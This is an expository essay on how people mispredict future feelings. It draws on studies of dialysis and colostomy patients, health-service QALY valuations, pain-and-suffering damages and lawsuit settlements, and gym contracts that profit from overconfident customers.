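Exaggeration can help if it makes up for another mistake. Suppose the prize would give her 8 points and the work still takes away 5, but she is a procrastinator who gives future pleasures half their proper weight. With an accurate forecast, she would count the prize as 4 points and never start. If she expects 12 points, she counts it as 6, does the work and gains 3.

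Overestimating how bad something will feel can also help or harm people. A man who overestimates how much a rejection will hurt may prepare thoroughly for a job interview, or he may not apply at all. Even if he prepares well and gets the job, he may have spent weeks dreading a rejection that would have bothered him for an afternoon.

If people exaggerate their future feelings more after they have chosen a goal, as Morewedge and Buechel found, some of the exaggeration comes too late to affect the choice and may help them follow it through. Someone deciding whether to train as a nurse has good reason to ask several nurses how they felt at work this week. Once she has started the course, overestimating how happy she will be on graduation day may do no harm.

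## Illness and disability as imagined and as lived

Healthy people tend to rate life with an illness lower than patients who have it do. In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance reported that dialysis patients put their quality of life at .56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed .39. Researchers have since found similar gaps for many other conditions. These gaps matter when people decide whether to accept an operation and when health services decide which treatments to pay for.

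Healthy people may mispredict how illness feels. But patients might also use the scale differently, have come to want different things from life, or have forgotten how good it felt to be well.

### The moods of dialysis patients

Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, measured people's moods during an ordinary week. They studied 49 people with kidney failure who had been on dialysis for 3.3 years on average. Most dialysis patients spend about three hours, three times a week, attached to a machine that filters their blood, and must limit what they eat and drink. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

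Everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day. At each beep, they rated their mood at that moment from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant), and each person gave about 40 ratings. At the end of the week, both groups read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated what their mood would be if they lived it. Patients also estimated what their mood would be if they had never had kidney disease.

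| Average mood | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | |

The patients' moods were only 0.13 points lower than the healthy group's, which was not significant (p = .16). A study of this size could have missed a modest difference, and the reported statistics imply that the true one could plausibly be as large as about 0.3 points. But healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about 1.05 points, more than three times that upper figure. People rarely mispredict whether they will feel good or bad, but these healthy people did, expecting to feel bad on average when the patients felt good.

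Patients with kidney failure made a similar mistake about health. They thought that if their kidneys had never failed, they would be 0.55 points happier than they were in a typical week, but the healthy people were hardly happier than the patients.

Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample might have been unusually cheerful, but most of those who declined filled in a short questionnaire, and their average mood was 0.74. A more serious limitation is that nobody measured the patients' moods before they became ill. The study can therefore show that they felt about as good as similar healthy people, but not that each had returned to their own earlier level. The sample also excluded people with dementia and anyone who had already died, and the healthy group was recruited through newspaper advertisements.

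### Scales, values and memory

A patient who is used to feeling tired might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". Riis and colleagues could not rule out this difference in how people use the scale, but they doubted it because of earlier experiments in which people rated disorders such as acne and arthritis. If people with and without a disorder had been using the scale differently, defining its points more precisely should have narrowed the gap between their ratings, but if anything the gap widened.

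Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, suggest that patients and healthy people judge from different starting points. Differences between conditions look larger the closer those conditions are to one's own. Someone who uses a wheelchair may see a great difference between paralysis of the legs and paralysis of all four limbs, while a person who can walk may rate both near the bottom of the scale. If so, the two groups can give different ratings without either being wrong about what the condition is like.

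The time trade-off method avoids some of these problems because the answers don't depend on what anyone means by "pleasant". People say how many years of full health they would value as much as, for example, ten years with a condition. Someone who answers "six" values a year with the condition at 0.6 of a year in full health.

In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) used this method to value life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag. They surveyed 95 people who had a colostomy, 100 whose colostomy had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. Current patients valued life with a colostomy much more highly than the public did, so rating scales alone don't explain the gap.

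The former patients valued life with a colostomy about as much as the public did, which counts against the idea that illness changes what people care about even after it ends. A keen runner who loses a leg may take up photography and find that it matters to her just as much. If such changes outlasted the illness, former patients should have valued life with a colostomy as current patients do. What they cared about might still have changed while they were ill and then changed back. Even then, a healthy person who ignores such a change when predicting how she would feel makes a forecasting error, because the new interest would affect her feelings.

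Smith and his co-authors suggest that former patients don't remember how they felt and instead rely on a theory about what a colostomy must do to a person's life. But these patients' colostomies had been reversible, and they may have been less happy at the time than people who knew theirs were permanent. If so, some of them may have remembered correctly.

Forgetting how good they used to feel does not seem to make patients underrate the harm of their illness. In the dialysis study, patients imagined a healthy life as better than healthy people found it. Kidney patients also recall life before a transplant as worse than they rated it at the time. Both errors make the illness seem more harmful, so correcting them would widen the gap between patients' and the public's views of it.

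The dialysis results therefore support the view that the gap exists mainly because healthy people mispredict, at least for mood. Healthy people also underrate their own moods, as the table shows, and this may widen the gap a little, because someone who underrates her own life may underrate other people's as well. Riis and colleagues attribute the misprediction more to people's failure to foresee that they will adapt than to the focusing illusion, which seems the obvious explanation, and they cite two studies as evidence against the illusion.

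### When a disability might be temporary

People come to like a poster more when they can't exchange it. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether something similar happens with a disability. They followed patients who had just had a colostomy or an ileostomy, a similar opening from the small intestine. Some openings were permanent, while surgeons might be able to close others later. Whether an opening is permanent depends mostly on anatomy, so the two groups had nearly the same disability but different prospects of having it reversed.

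The table covers the 33 people who still had their opening and who answered the questions both one week and six months after leaving hospital. The life satisfaction scale ran from 1 to 7 and the quality of life scale from 0 to 10.

| Type of opening | People | Life satisfaction, one week | Life satisfaction, six months | Quality of life, one week | Quality of life, six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
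| Permanent | 19 | 4.02 | 4.52 | 5.32 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 14 | 4.62 | 3.95 | 5.50 | 5.29 |

People with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied over time and people with a reversible one did not, and this difference between the groups was significant on both measures (p = .03). The reversible group's scores fell, but in the full analysis the fall was too small to distinguish from no change.

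Smith and his co-authors think hope can interfere with adaptation. People may put off getting used to a colostomy bag if they expect to be rid of it, or may keep comparing their life with the one they hope to get back. The result could also reflect who was left in the reversible group. At least 13 people in that group had their colostomies closed during the study, and the researchers stopped counting their answers from then on. Those who remained may have been waiting longer than they had hoped, perhaps because of complications, and that alone could have made them dissatisfied.

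Peeters, Smith and colleagues (2011) give a further reason for caution in *After Adversity Strikes*. Using a broader measure that included mood, they found no significant difference between patients with permanent and reversible colostomies in what appears to be the same group.

Researchers mainly wanted to know whether people who have just become disabled still underestimate how well they will adapt, and found that they overestimate it. In the first month after leaving hospital, colostomy patients expected their well-being to rise by about ten points out of 100. It rose by about four, and afterwards they recalled a rise of about nine. People who had recently lost a limb expected their well-being to rise from 56.2 to 63.4 in three months, but it ended at 56.1.

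The German widows and widowers also made their forecasts after the event, and they were too pessimistic. But they were looking five years ahead, and these patients only one to six months. The amputees answered the first survey about six weeks after surgery, when they may already have adapted a good deal, and many amputees have other illnesses, such as diabetes, that get worse. People may therefore be too pessimistic about a disability before it happens and too optimistic about the next few months once it has.

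### Disabilities that leave a lasting mark

Richard Lucas used two large national panel surveys to track the same people's life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. He followed 679 people for about seven years on either side of the disability, and another 272 for shorter periods. Their life satisfaction fell and, on average, did not recover.

Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed one of the same panels with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much people adapt to disability, and their estimates depend partly on the model they use.

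The panel results conflict less with the dialysis study than they first appear to. Riis and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction on a 7-point scale, and patients averaged 1.1, compared with 1.3 for healthy people. The sample was so small that the true difference could have been as large as about 0.7 points. Poole (2022) studied British adults of working age from 2009 to 2018 and found that severe but short-term disabilities lowered life satisfaction by around half a point on a 7-point scale in the first year. The dialysis study could have missed a loss of that size. As with unemployment, people can also overestimate a loss that does last.

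Some conditions seem harder to adapt to than others. In Poole's data, the number of areas of life in which someone had substantial difficulty mattered more than any other feature of the disability. People with little money also adapt more slowly. Pain reverses the usual gap between patients and the public. In *A reversal in the public/patient discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) report that people with pain value life with it less highly than people without it do. They had reasoned that outsiders would underestimate conditions that have no clear outward sign. A bad back is harder to see than a wheelchair, so its burden is harder to overestimate. People in pain also keep noticing it.

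Depression is a special case, because low mood is part of the illness. Riis and colleagues suggest that a health service choosing between serious conditions such as paraplegia and depression might give some weight to how patients feel from day to day. Members of the public asked to imagine the two could easily rank them in the wrong order if they overestimate how bad a visible disability feels and underestimate an invisible one.

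### Who should say how bad an illness is?

Health economists compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. They calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a weight for how good life is in a given state of health. The weight is 1 for full health and lower for an illness, depending on how good life with that illness is.

Suppose the public values a condition at 0.6 and patients value it at 0.8. One treatment keeps people alive for ten more years with the condition. Another cures people who would have lived ten years with it anyway. Each costs £120,000.

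| Treatment | QALYs gained, public's weight | Cost per QALY | QALYs gained, patients' weight | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years with the condition | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | £20,000 | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | £15,000 |
| Cure for ten years | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 | £30,000 | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 | £60,000 |

Extending a patient's life looks less worthwhile with the public's weight, because each added year counts for less, while curing patients looks less worthwhile with their own weight, because they have less to gain. A health service that will pay no more than £25,000 per QALY would refuse to fund the cure on either set of figures.

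QALY totals would no longer add up if each calculation used whichever weight favours patients, though that might seem fairer. Saving someone's life for ten years would gain 8 QALYs and curing them for the same ten years would gain another 4, for a total of 12, when ten years in full health should count as 10. Using the less favourable weight each time would give 6 + 2 = 8.

People who prefer the public's weights argue that the public pays for the health service and that anyone might need it. Those who prefer the patients' weights argue that patients know what the condition is like. The evidence on misprediction strengthens the second argument, since part of the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 may be a mistake. But the mistake concerns how people feel, and a weight is supposed to cover everything they value about their health. If the weights came from momentary moods, the dialysis study would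 imply that restoring a patient's kidneys gains almost nothing apart from extra years. Few dialysis patients would agree. Fadlallah, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Health-related quality of life in kidney transplant recipients*, note that transplants are associated with better health-related quality of life than dialysis, and that measure covers physical health as well as mood. (Whether people's contentment with a restricted life should count in full is a problem that philosophers discuss under the name of adaptive preferences.)

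Health agencies differ on whose valuations of illness to use. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service. Patients describe their health on its preferred questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. NICE requires the values attached to those descriptions to come from a representative sample of the UK public, who must choose between states of health rather than only rate them. Sweden's agency for subsidising medicines prefers values from people who are in the state of health being valued.

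NICE has recently changed the values it uses to weigh quality of life, but it still takes them from the public. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, a note for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the newer set. NICE's *Modular update* (2026) describes a test of the new values on 39 past decisions.

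| Type of treatment | Decisions | Effect of the new values |
|---|---|---|
| For cancer | 17 | All became more cost-effective |
| Lengthens life, other conditions | 11 | 7 became more cost-effective |
| Doesn't lengthen life, other conditions | 11 | All became less cost-effective |

One would expect this pattern from raising a weight from 0.6 towards 0.8. The treatments that fared worse included some for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. NICE accepts that the change is likely to disadvantage some disabled people, and plans to brief its committees about it. It still regards the new values as more accurate because they reflect what the public wants now rather than in the 1990s.

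### Choosing treatment

Patients who overestimate how bad life would be after an operation may refuse one that would help them. People with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, often refuse to have their colon removed, although evidence suggests that surgery might improve their quality of life. They may have other reasons, such as the risk of the operation. But someone who refuses only because she can't imagine being happy with an ostomy bag is relying on the kind of forecast that healthy people get wrong.

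People can also expect too much from treatment. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant overestimate how much it will improve their lives, and patients who overestimate how long they will live tend to choose more aggressive treatment. In a survey of women who had had breast surgery, just under half said their experiences matched their expectations. Pain after reconstruction was often worse than expected, and wearing a prosthesis was often better. A surgeon who tells all patients only that they will adapt would mislead some of them about the part of the treatment that goes badly.

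More detail doesn't necessarily produce a better forecast either. *Impact of Disgust on Intentions to Undergo Colorectal Surgery* reports an online experiment in which 319 Americans imagined needing surgery for bowel cancer. Those who received detailed information and pictures about caring for a stoma (the opening in the abdomen) were significantly less willing to have the operation. The participants weren't patients, and disgust may wear off for someone who changes a bag every day. The pictures showed what is new and unpleasant in the first week, but not the rest of life with a stoma. Patients still need to learn how to care for one, and almost half of 381 ostomy patients in another survey said that their doctors and nurses had not communicated adequately. The timing and balance of the information probably matter as much as the amount.

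Reports from patients may help more. The spread of moods in the dialysis study allows a rough comparison, using the same model of surrogation as for speed dates and other events. Patients' average moods had a standard deviation of about 0.49. If a person would react as these patients did, and predicted their own mood by copying that of one patient chosen at random, they would typically be wrong by about 0.7 points. Healthy people's forecasts were too low by 1.08 points on average, and any differences between individuals would add to their typical error. Even one patient's report should therefore predict mood better than imagination does. The study did not test this by giving healthy people such reports.

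The best people for a doctor to ask about life with a condition are those who have had it for a year or two and can say how they feel now. Former colostomy patients may describe life with a colostomy in ways that current patients would not recognise, and people who have just left hospital expect more improvement than they get. The people asked should include some who are coping badly, because those who volunteer to talk to new patients are probably the ones who cope well.

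The *Happily Hopeless* study had only 33 people at the end, so its evidence is too weak to justify hiding a real chance of reversing a colostomy to help the patient adapt. A patient who doesn't know that reversal is possible also can't ask for it. Smith and colleagues question the habit of giving optimistic news because it seems kind, but they don't recommend permanent colostomies where temporary ones are possible. A doctor could give an honest estimate of the chance of reversal and the likely wait, and suggest arranging daily life as though the bag will stay.

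### Deciding in advance

An advance directive records which treatments a person would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Most people who write one have never experienced the condition it covers, and they cannot correct it once it takes effect.

Suppose a healthy man writes that he would refuse long-term dialysis. If his reason is that he would be miserable, the evidence suggests that he is probably wrong. Once he has lost the ability to make decisions, he can't start dialysis, find it bearable and change his mind, as other patients can. But if he refuses because he doesn't want a machine to prolong his life once he no longer recognises his family, he isn't predicting his mood, so studies of patients' moods can't show that he is mistaken.

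A directive is therefore easier to apply well if it gives reasons. "No dialysis, because I could not enjoy life on it" lets a doctor or relative ask whether the prediction holds, while "no dialysis if I can't recognise my children" does not depend on a prediction. The man could also ask for a trial of treatment, after which his family and doctors would judge from his behaviour whether he seemed distressed.

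But the research on adaptation can't settle most of these cases, because it comes from people who were able to fill in questionnaires. Riis and colleagues excluded patients with dementia. Finding new interests and making sense of what has happened can help a person adapt to dialysis, but severe dementia damages the abilities needed to do either. Someone writing a directive for severe dementia therefore can't assume that they would feel as good as the patients in the study did.

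## Compensation for pain and suffering in law

Courts, like health services, have to judge how bad it is to live with an injury. A court can order someone who wrongfully injures another person to pay for costs such as medical bills and lost wages. It can also award non-economic damages, which cover harms without a market price, mainly pain, distress and lost enjoyment of life. In the United States a jury usually chooses the amount, and a judge can reduce it.

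*Compensatory Damages*, a chapter of a CALI law textbook, includes a case in which a court awarded an injured man $114,307 for medical care, lost wages and rehabilitation, with a separate figure for each. The court added $60,000 for past and future pain and suffering, which could not be calculated from bills or pay records. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Settlement of Civil Lawsuits* (Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur, 2008) cites research finding that pain and suffering accounts for about half the money awarded in personal injury cases.

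### The argument for lower awards

To choose a figure, jurors have to predict how someone will feel for years or decades. Sunstein (2008), in *Illusory Losses*, argues that they are likely to overestimate how much injuries reduce happiness. The argument for lower awards has four steps:

1. Damages for pain and suffering should match the wellbeing that the injured person loses.
2. People adapt to many injuries more than jurors expect.
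3. Jurors award more money when they expect a larger loss.
4. Awards for many injuries are therefore too high.

Suppose an injury lowers a woman's wellbeing by 3 points on a 10-point scale. Over two years the loss shrinks evenly to 1 point, and it stays there for another 28 years. Her loss averages 2 points over the first two years and is 1 point after that, so it totals (2 × 2) + (1 × 28) = 32 point-years. A juror who assumes the loss will stay at 3 points expects 3 × 30 = 90 point-years.

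The total depends heavily on where the loss settles. If it settles at f points, the total is (3 + f) + 28f, or 3 + 29f.

| Loss after two years | Total over 30 years | Share of the juror's 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 19% |
| 1 | 32 | 36% |
| 1.5 | 46.5 | 52% |
| 2 | 61 | 68% |
| 3 | 90 | 100% |

The speed of recovery matters much less. If the loss took four years to shrink to 1 point, the total would rise only from 32 to 34.

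Researchers disagree most about how far people recover. Bronsteen and colleagues cite Oswald and Powdthavee's study as showing that moderately disabled people regain about half of their lost happiness within two years, which would make the total 46.5. Lucas found no recovery on average, which would make it 90. If Lucas is right, the juror can only be wrong about the size of the initial loss.

Jurors may also award too little for some injuries. According to Bronsteen and colleagues, Sunstein expects them to overcompensate striking injuries that people adapt to, such as paraplegia, and to undercompensate less striking ones that people don't adapt to, such as chronic headaches. If headaches lower a man's wellbeing by 1.5 points for 30 years, he loses 45 in total. A jury that assumed both losses were constant would think the woman had lost twice as much as he had (90 against 45), but she actually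 lost less (32).

The research supports this claim about relative awards better than the claim that awards are too high overall. At $10,000 per point-year, the woman should receive $320,000, not $900,000. But the law doesn't set a price per point-year. A jury that overestimates her loss but puts a low price on each point-year could still award her too little.

### Do jurors mispredict?

Much of the evidence about jurors is indirect. Sunstein reasons that people who misjudge how a loss would affect their own happiness are very likely to misjudge how it affects other people's. Healthy people expected dialysis to feel much worse than patients found it. But jurors see the plaintiff, hear evidence from both sides and discuss it with one another, so they might do better than people filling in a questionnaire.

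*Hedonic Damages, Hedonic Adaptation, and Disability* (Bagenstos and Schlanger, 2007) argues that a trial makes the error worse, because it keeps jurors' attention on the injury and the plaintiff's lawyers have good reason to play down any adaptation. One lawyer complains that clients who keep a diary for the court write "good" or "not bad today". A handbook for lawyers warns that plaintiffs may not be the best witnesses, because they have learned to compensate for their injuries. Another lawyer advises keeping the plaintiff out of the courtroom except to testify.

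Medical witnesses may not correct the error, since a review of more than a dozen studies found that health professionals also underestimate disabled people's quality of life. Knowing a disabled person may help more. Schkade and Kahneman found that people who had known someone with paraplegia gave higher estimates of how often paraplegics are in a good mood than people who had not. However, Bagenstos and Schlanger report that lawyers often keep disabled people off juries. Asking jurors to think about the rest of the plaintiff's life might not be enough. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a study in which a similar exercise did not change healthy people's low estimates of life with paraplegia.

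Bagenstos and Schlanger's main example is a Texas case about a four-year-old boy who lost three toes in a badly maintained escalator. The evidence showed that he was happy and played many sports, and he testified that he could do everything he used to do. The jury nevertheless awarded large sums for his future. An appeal court upheld $1.5 million for future physical impairment, an amount the trial judge had already reduced. It also restored $1 million for future pain and mental anguish, which the trial judge had cut to $308,394. (The parties later settled, so the judgment no longer stands.)

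This is weaker evidence of misprediction than Bagenstos and Schlanger suggest. The appeal court only had to find enough evidence for the jury's verdict, not agree with it. Witnesses had said that the boy would have trouble running, climbing and standing for long periods, and that he might lose his other two toes. A small child's cheerfulness is also a poor guide to how he will feel at 16.

Awards can also change for reasons unrelated to forecasts, such as how the court asks for them. *Measuring Damages for Lost Enjoyment of Life* (Poser, Bornstein and McGorty, 2003) reports an experiment in which some mock jurors learned that lost enjoyment of life was a separate harm from pain and suffering. They awarded more than others only if they also had to give a separate sum for each harm. Correcting jurors' forecasts would not remove this effect.

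### Losses that people may not feel

Even a perfect forecast of someone's feelings may leave out part of what they have lost. In *Pain and Suffering Awards*, Ubel and Loewenstein (2008) accept that people adapt to conditions as serious as paraplegia and blindness, and so awards based only on feelings would be small. They think awards should be larger than that, because people reasonably care about what they can do as well as how they feel. They propose dividing the decision into three judgments and giving each to the people most competent to make it.

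Some patients' own choices support this view. In the colostomy study by Smith and colleagues, current patients would have given up 19 months of the next ten years to live without a colostomy. Healthy people would have given up 44 months, so they may have exaggerated the harm, but the patients also thought the colostomy had made their lives worse. But Bagenstos and Schlanger cite research in which many disabled people said they would refuse a risk-free operation to cure their disability, because they feared they would no longer be the same person.

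The right award also depends on its purpose. Viscusi's *Pain and Suffering* describes three possible aims: discouraging people from causing injuries, restoring victims to their earlier level of welfare, and giving them the insurance they would have chosen beforehand. All three may imply the same payment for lost wages but usually imply different payments for pain.

Adaptation matters most for the second aim. A man who has adapted to losing a leg might think $300,000 makes up for it, though before the injury he would have demanded more to give up the leg. Bagenstos and Schlanger discuss an argument by Kahneman and two legal scholars that either amount could count as the harm done. A court that wants to discourage careless driving might prefer the higher one. Bagenstos and Schlanger reply that the law should not endorse healthy people's dread of disability, and that payments for pain, care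 and lost opportunities would already cover much of what people fear.

### Awards that treat disability as a tragedy

Damages for lost enjoyment of life are called hedonic damages. Some American states award them separately, while others include them in damages for pain and suffering or for disability. Bagenstos and Schlanger would abolish them for disabling injuries, but want courts to award damages for physical pain, medical care, equipment, personal assistance and lost opportunities to work and take part in society. They don't want to reduce total compensation, which could stay the same or increase.

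Bagenstos and Schlanger object to hedonic damages partly because these awards encourage pity and draw attention away from barriers that society could remove, such as buildings without ramps. Their example is Eric Nemmers, who was born with an intellectual disability and cerebral palsy because of negligent medical care. A judge decided that $400,000 for his lost enjoyment of life could buy things to occupy him, such as a big-screen television or a birthday party with a magician. Bagenstos and Schlanger would have preferred the money to go towards help with literacy, job training and independent living.

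They also worry that a plaintiff who repeatedly testifies that her life is ruined may come to believe it, which could slow her adaptation. They compare her to applicants for disability benefits, who must prove they can't work and rarely leave the benefit system afterwards. But many may stay because they really can't work. Research has found that talking about trauma sometimes reduces distress and sometimes increases it, especially when the talking goes on for a long time.

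Bagenstos and Schlanger's proposal is hardest to defend for people who don't adapt. They imagine a gifted amateur pianist who loses her hands and never finds anything she enjoys as much as playing. She would receive nothing for that loss. They answer that the law already leaves many real harms uncompensated, such as grief over the death of a close friend. They also doubt that jurors could reliably pick out the people who have truly lost enjoyment, though this doubt is only as strong as the evidence that jurors mispredict.

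Many others would be in the pianist's position if people adapt less than Bagenstos and Schlanger believe. They claim that becoming disabled typically causes little or no permanent loss of enjoyment of life. Hiller reviewed the research in *How Does Disability Affect Wellbeing?* and concluded that this is probably untrue. Lucas's results also count against it.

### Adapting before the trial

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and avoids a trial. Bronsteen and colleagues argue that adaptation makes settlement more likely, because injured people come to want less money while they wait.

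A standard economic model of settlement compares what each side can expect from a trial. Suppose a woman sues over an injury for $100,000 with a 50 per cent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. She can expect to gain $40,000 from a trial and the defendant can expect to lose $60,000, so both would benefit from settling for any amount in between. In this model, adapting to her injury doesn't change the settlement range, because it doesn't change what a jury would award.

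Bronsteen and colleagues say that plaintiffs also want an outcome that seems fair. In their example, a woman who has recently lost a limb thinks $280,000 would be fair compensation for her pain and suffering. Two years later, about the time a federal case takes to reach trial, she has adapted and thinks $140,000 would be enough. If the defendant offered $200,000 throughout, she would refuse it at first and accept it later.

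This account assumes that newly injured people exaggerate their future loss. If the woman had foreseen that she would adapt, she would have asked for less from the start. Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from healthy people imagining a disability, but they see every reason to expect the same error from people who have just been injured. The amputees and colostomy patients described earlier made the opposite error, expecting to improve more in the first months than they did. A plaintiff like them might want more money as the trial approached.

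In *Emotional Adaptation and Lawsuit Settlements*, Huang (2008) calls the argument a "facile application" of the research, because people care about more than happiness and may sue for justice or revenge. Someone who has adapted to a lost limb may still be furious with the driver who caused the accident. Bronsteen and colleagues expect the sense of having been wronged to fade as the injury comes to seem less serious, but they don't test this. In another reply, *Accounting for Happiness in Civil Settlements*, Swedloff (2008) discusses the German and British panel studies of disability. Since researchers disagree about how much recovery those surveys show, the amount a plaintiff would accept to settle may fall by much less than half. In *Describing the Effect of Adaptation on Settlement* (2009), Bronsteen and colleagues respond that both critics have mischaracterised many of their key arguments.

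Data from real lawsuits could help settle the dispute. Bronsteen and colleagues make three predictions, which they leave for others to test:

- Plaintiffs will lower their demands more for injuries they can adapt to, such as reduced mobility, than for injuries such as recurring migraines.
- Cases about injuries people can adapt to will settle more often.
- Those cases will also settle more often when the wait for trial is longer, even after allowing for the costs and information that build up during a long case.

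Researchers could test the third prediction in the federal court for eastern Virginia, which is known for its fast trials. If the prediction is right, fewer cases should settle there than in slower courts with similar costs and procedures.

Lawyers may weaken the effect by telling clients what a jury would probably award. But about 95 per cent of personal injury plaintiffs have lawyers who are paid only if they win, and Bronsteen and colleagues think such lawyers usually prefer to settle early. Talking about a settlement might also remind plaintiffs of their injuries and undo some of their adaptation. Bronsteen and colleagues consider this unlikely, because late negotiations are mostly between lawyers and about money.

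A settlement saves both sides the cost of a trial, but a plaintiff who lowers her price may leave more money with the person who injured her. Whether that is unfair depends on what damages should cover. She may be settling for too little if they should cover lost abilities as well as lost happiness, but a jury might have given her too much if they should cover only lost happiness. Defendants who know about adaptation could also delay negotiations on purpose, and Bronsteen and colleagues accept that this might make early settlements less common.

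### Has the law changed?

No court or legislature appears to have lowered awards because of research on adaptation. In the cases that Bagenstos and Schlanger discuss, courts often upheld awards on the assumption that disability makes life less enjoyable.

Legislatures have limited non-economic damages for reasons other than jurors' forecasting errors, including concern that awards are unpredictable. California passed a cap for medical malpractice cases in 1975, more than 20 years before Gilbert and colleagues published their first studies of the impact bias. A cap is also a poor way to correct jurors' forecasts, because it limits large awards for constant pain, which people may never get used to, as strictly as large awards for injuries they would soon adapt to.

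## Products that profit from mistaken predictions

Businesses can profit when customers mispredict how they will use or enjoy a product. A seller exploits such a mistake if it would earn less from customers who predicted correctly. The seller doesn't have to intend this or even know about it.

This definition leaves out sellers who hide a product's faults. It also leaves out mistakes that cost the seller money. For example, a swimming pool loses customers who would enjoy a swim but expect to hate it.

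### Paying for gym visits that never happen

DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Staff swiped a card at every visit, so the researchers didn't have to rely on members' memories. Two of the clubs offered these options, as well as single visits for $12:

| Option | Price | What happens at the end |
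|---|---|---|
| Monthly contract | $70 to $85 a month | Renews until the member cancels |
| Annual contract | Ten monthly fees, paid in advance | Expires after 12 months |
| Ten-visit pass | $100 | Member buys another |

The 866 members who chose a monthly contract without an employer subsidy paid an average of $75.26 a month over their first six months and went 4.36 times a month. Each visit cost them $17.27, compared with $10 with a pass. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, monthly members spent an average of $1,423, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes.

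The $75.26 monthly contract is cheaper than the pass for anyone who goes at least eight times a month. In a survey of 48 people at a Californian shopping mall, health club users expected to go 9.5 times in the next month. At that rate, each visit would cost $7.92 under the contract. But the New England members averaged 4.17 visits a month.

The people in the mall were not those in the attendance records, so the comparison can't show how wrong any one person was. Still, attendance was low in almost every group. When DellaVigna and Malmendier divided the members into 24 groups by club, sex and age, 23 averaged fewer than 4.75 visits. The researchers also asked the people in the mall to suppose they would go five times a month. Thirty of the 48 then preferred the pass to a $70 monthly contract, which suggests that most people choose sensibly once they have a realistic forecast.

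### Self-control, forgetting or feelings?

Members also kept paying after they had stopped going. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187. For a fifth of monthly members, the gap was at least four months, although they could cancel by letter or in person.

DellaVigna and Malmendier think the best explanation is that people overestimate their future self-control or efficiency. Suppose a workout takes 6 points of effort and brings 10 points of benefit later, and a man counts all future effort and benefit at half their value. On Sunday, Monday's effort counts as 3 and its benefit as 5, so he plans to go. On Monday, the effort counts as 6 and the benefit still counts as 5, so he stays home. If he doesn't foresee this, he will pay for a membership he seldom uses.

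He can put off cancelling in the same way. Suppose cancelling takes $10 worth of effort, each day of delay costs him $2.33 in fees, and he gives future costs 70 per cent of their proper weight. Cancelling today costs $10. Cancelling tomorrow seems to cost only 0.7 × ($10 + $2.33) = $8.63, so he decides to do it tomorrow. The next day he faces the same choice and puts it off again, until one day cancelling is unusually easy.

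In the researchers' calibration, in which the effort varied from day to day, people with this weakness who didn't know they had it took more than 60 days to cancel, about as long as the real members, while those who knew cancelled within 15 days on average. That counts against the idea that members knowingly overpaid to push themselves to exercise. Members doing that might well buy a membership, but they wouldn't keep paying for months after giving up.

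Some members may have forgotten to cancel, but that doesn't explain why people overpaid while they were still going, or why the people in the mall expected so many visits. Forgetting involves a mistaken prediction only when people don't expect to forget. People who expected to forget would be wary of a contract that renews automatically, yet 89 per cent of members chose the monthly contract first.

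Members of one health insurer could choose between a discount on the club's contracts and paying $6 a visit, and the insurer told them about both. The 1,566 who took a monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Pressure from sales staff is harder to rule out, because staff may have talked some people into a contract. DellaVigna and Malmendier also found a weak correlation (about .19) between paying more per visit and waiting longer to cancel, which fits the idea that one weakness causes both.

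The attendance records are evidence that people mispredict their behaviour, but they don't show that gym members mispredicted their feelings. A woman may know exactly how dull the treadmill is and still wrongly believe that she will use it three times a week. If anything, people's tendency to underestimate how good they will feel after exercise should make them too reluctant to join a gym.

### What the clubs gain

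If the monthly members had predicted correctly and bought passes, the clubs would have earned about $614 less from each of them. This is only a rough measure of what the clubs gain from the mistake, because clubs might have charged more for passes if more people had wanted them, and members might have gone less often if each visit had cost them money.

In earlier work, DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated the most profitable contract for customers who are overconfident about their self-control. Such a contract charges less per visit than the visit costs the health club, renews automatically and takes some effort to cancel. Typical contracts around Boston had all three features. Managers may not have had overconfidence in mind, since a club can find out by trial and error which contracts make money.

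Automatic renewal seems to cause much of the overpayment. Annual members also paid too much per visit in their first year ($15.22), but over the whole membership they did about as well as they would have with passes. Their contracts expired, so the people who rarely went tended to drop out. Monthly members paid extra to be able to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely than annual members to still be enrolled after 14 months.

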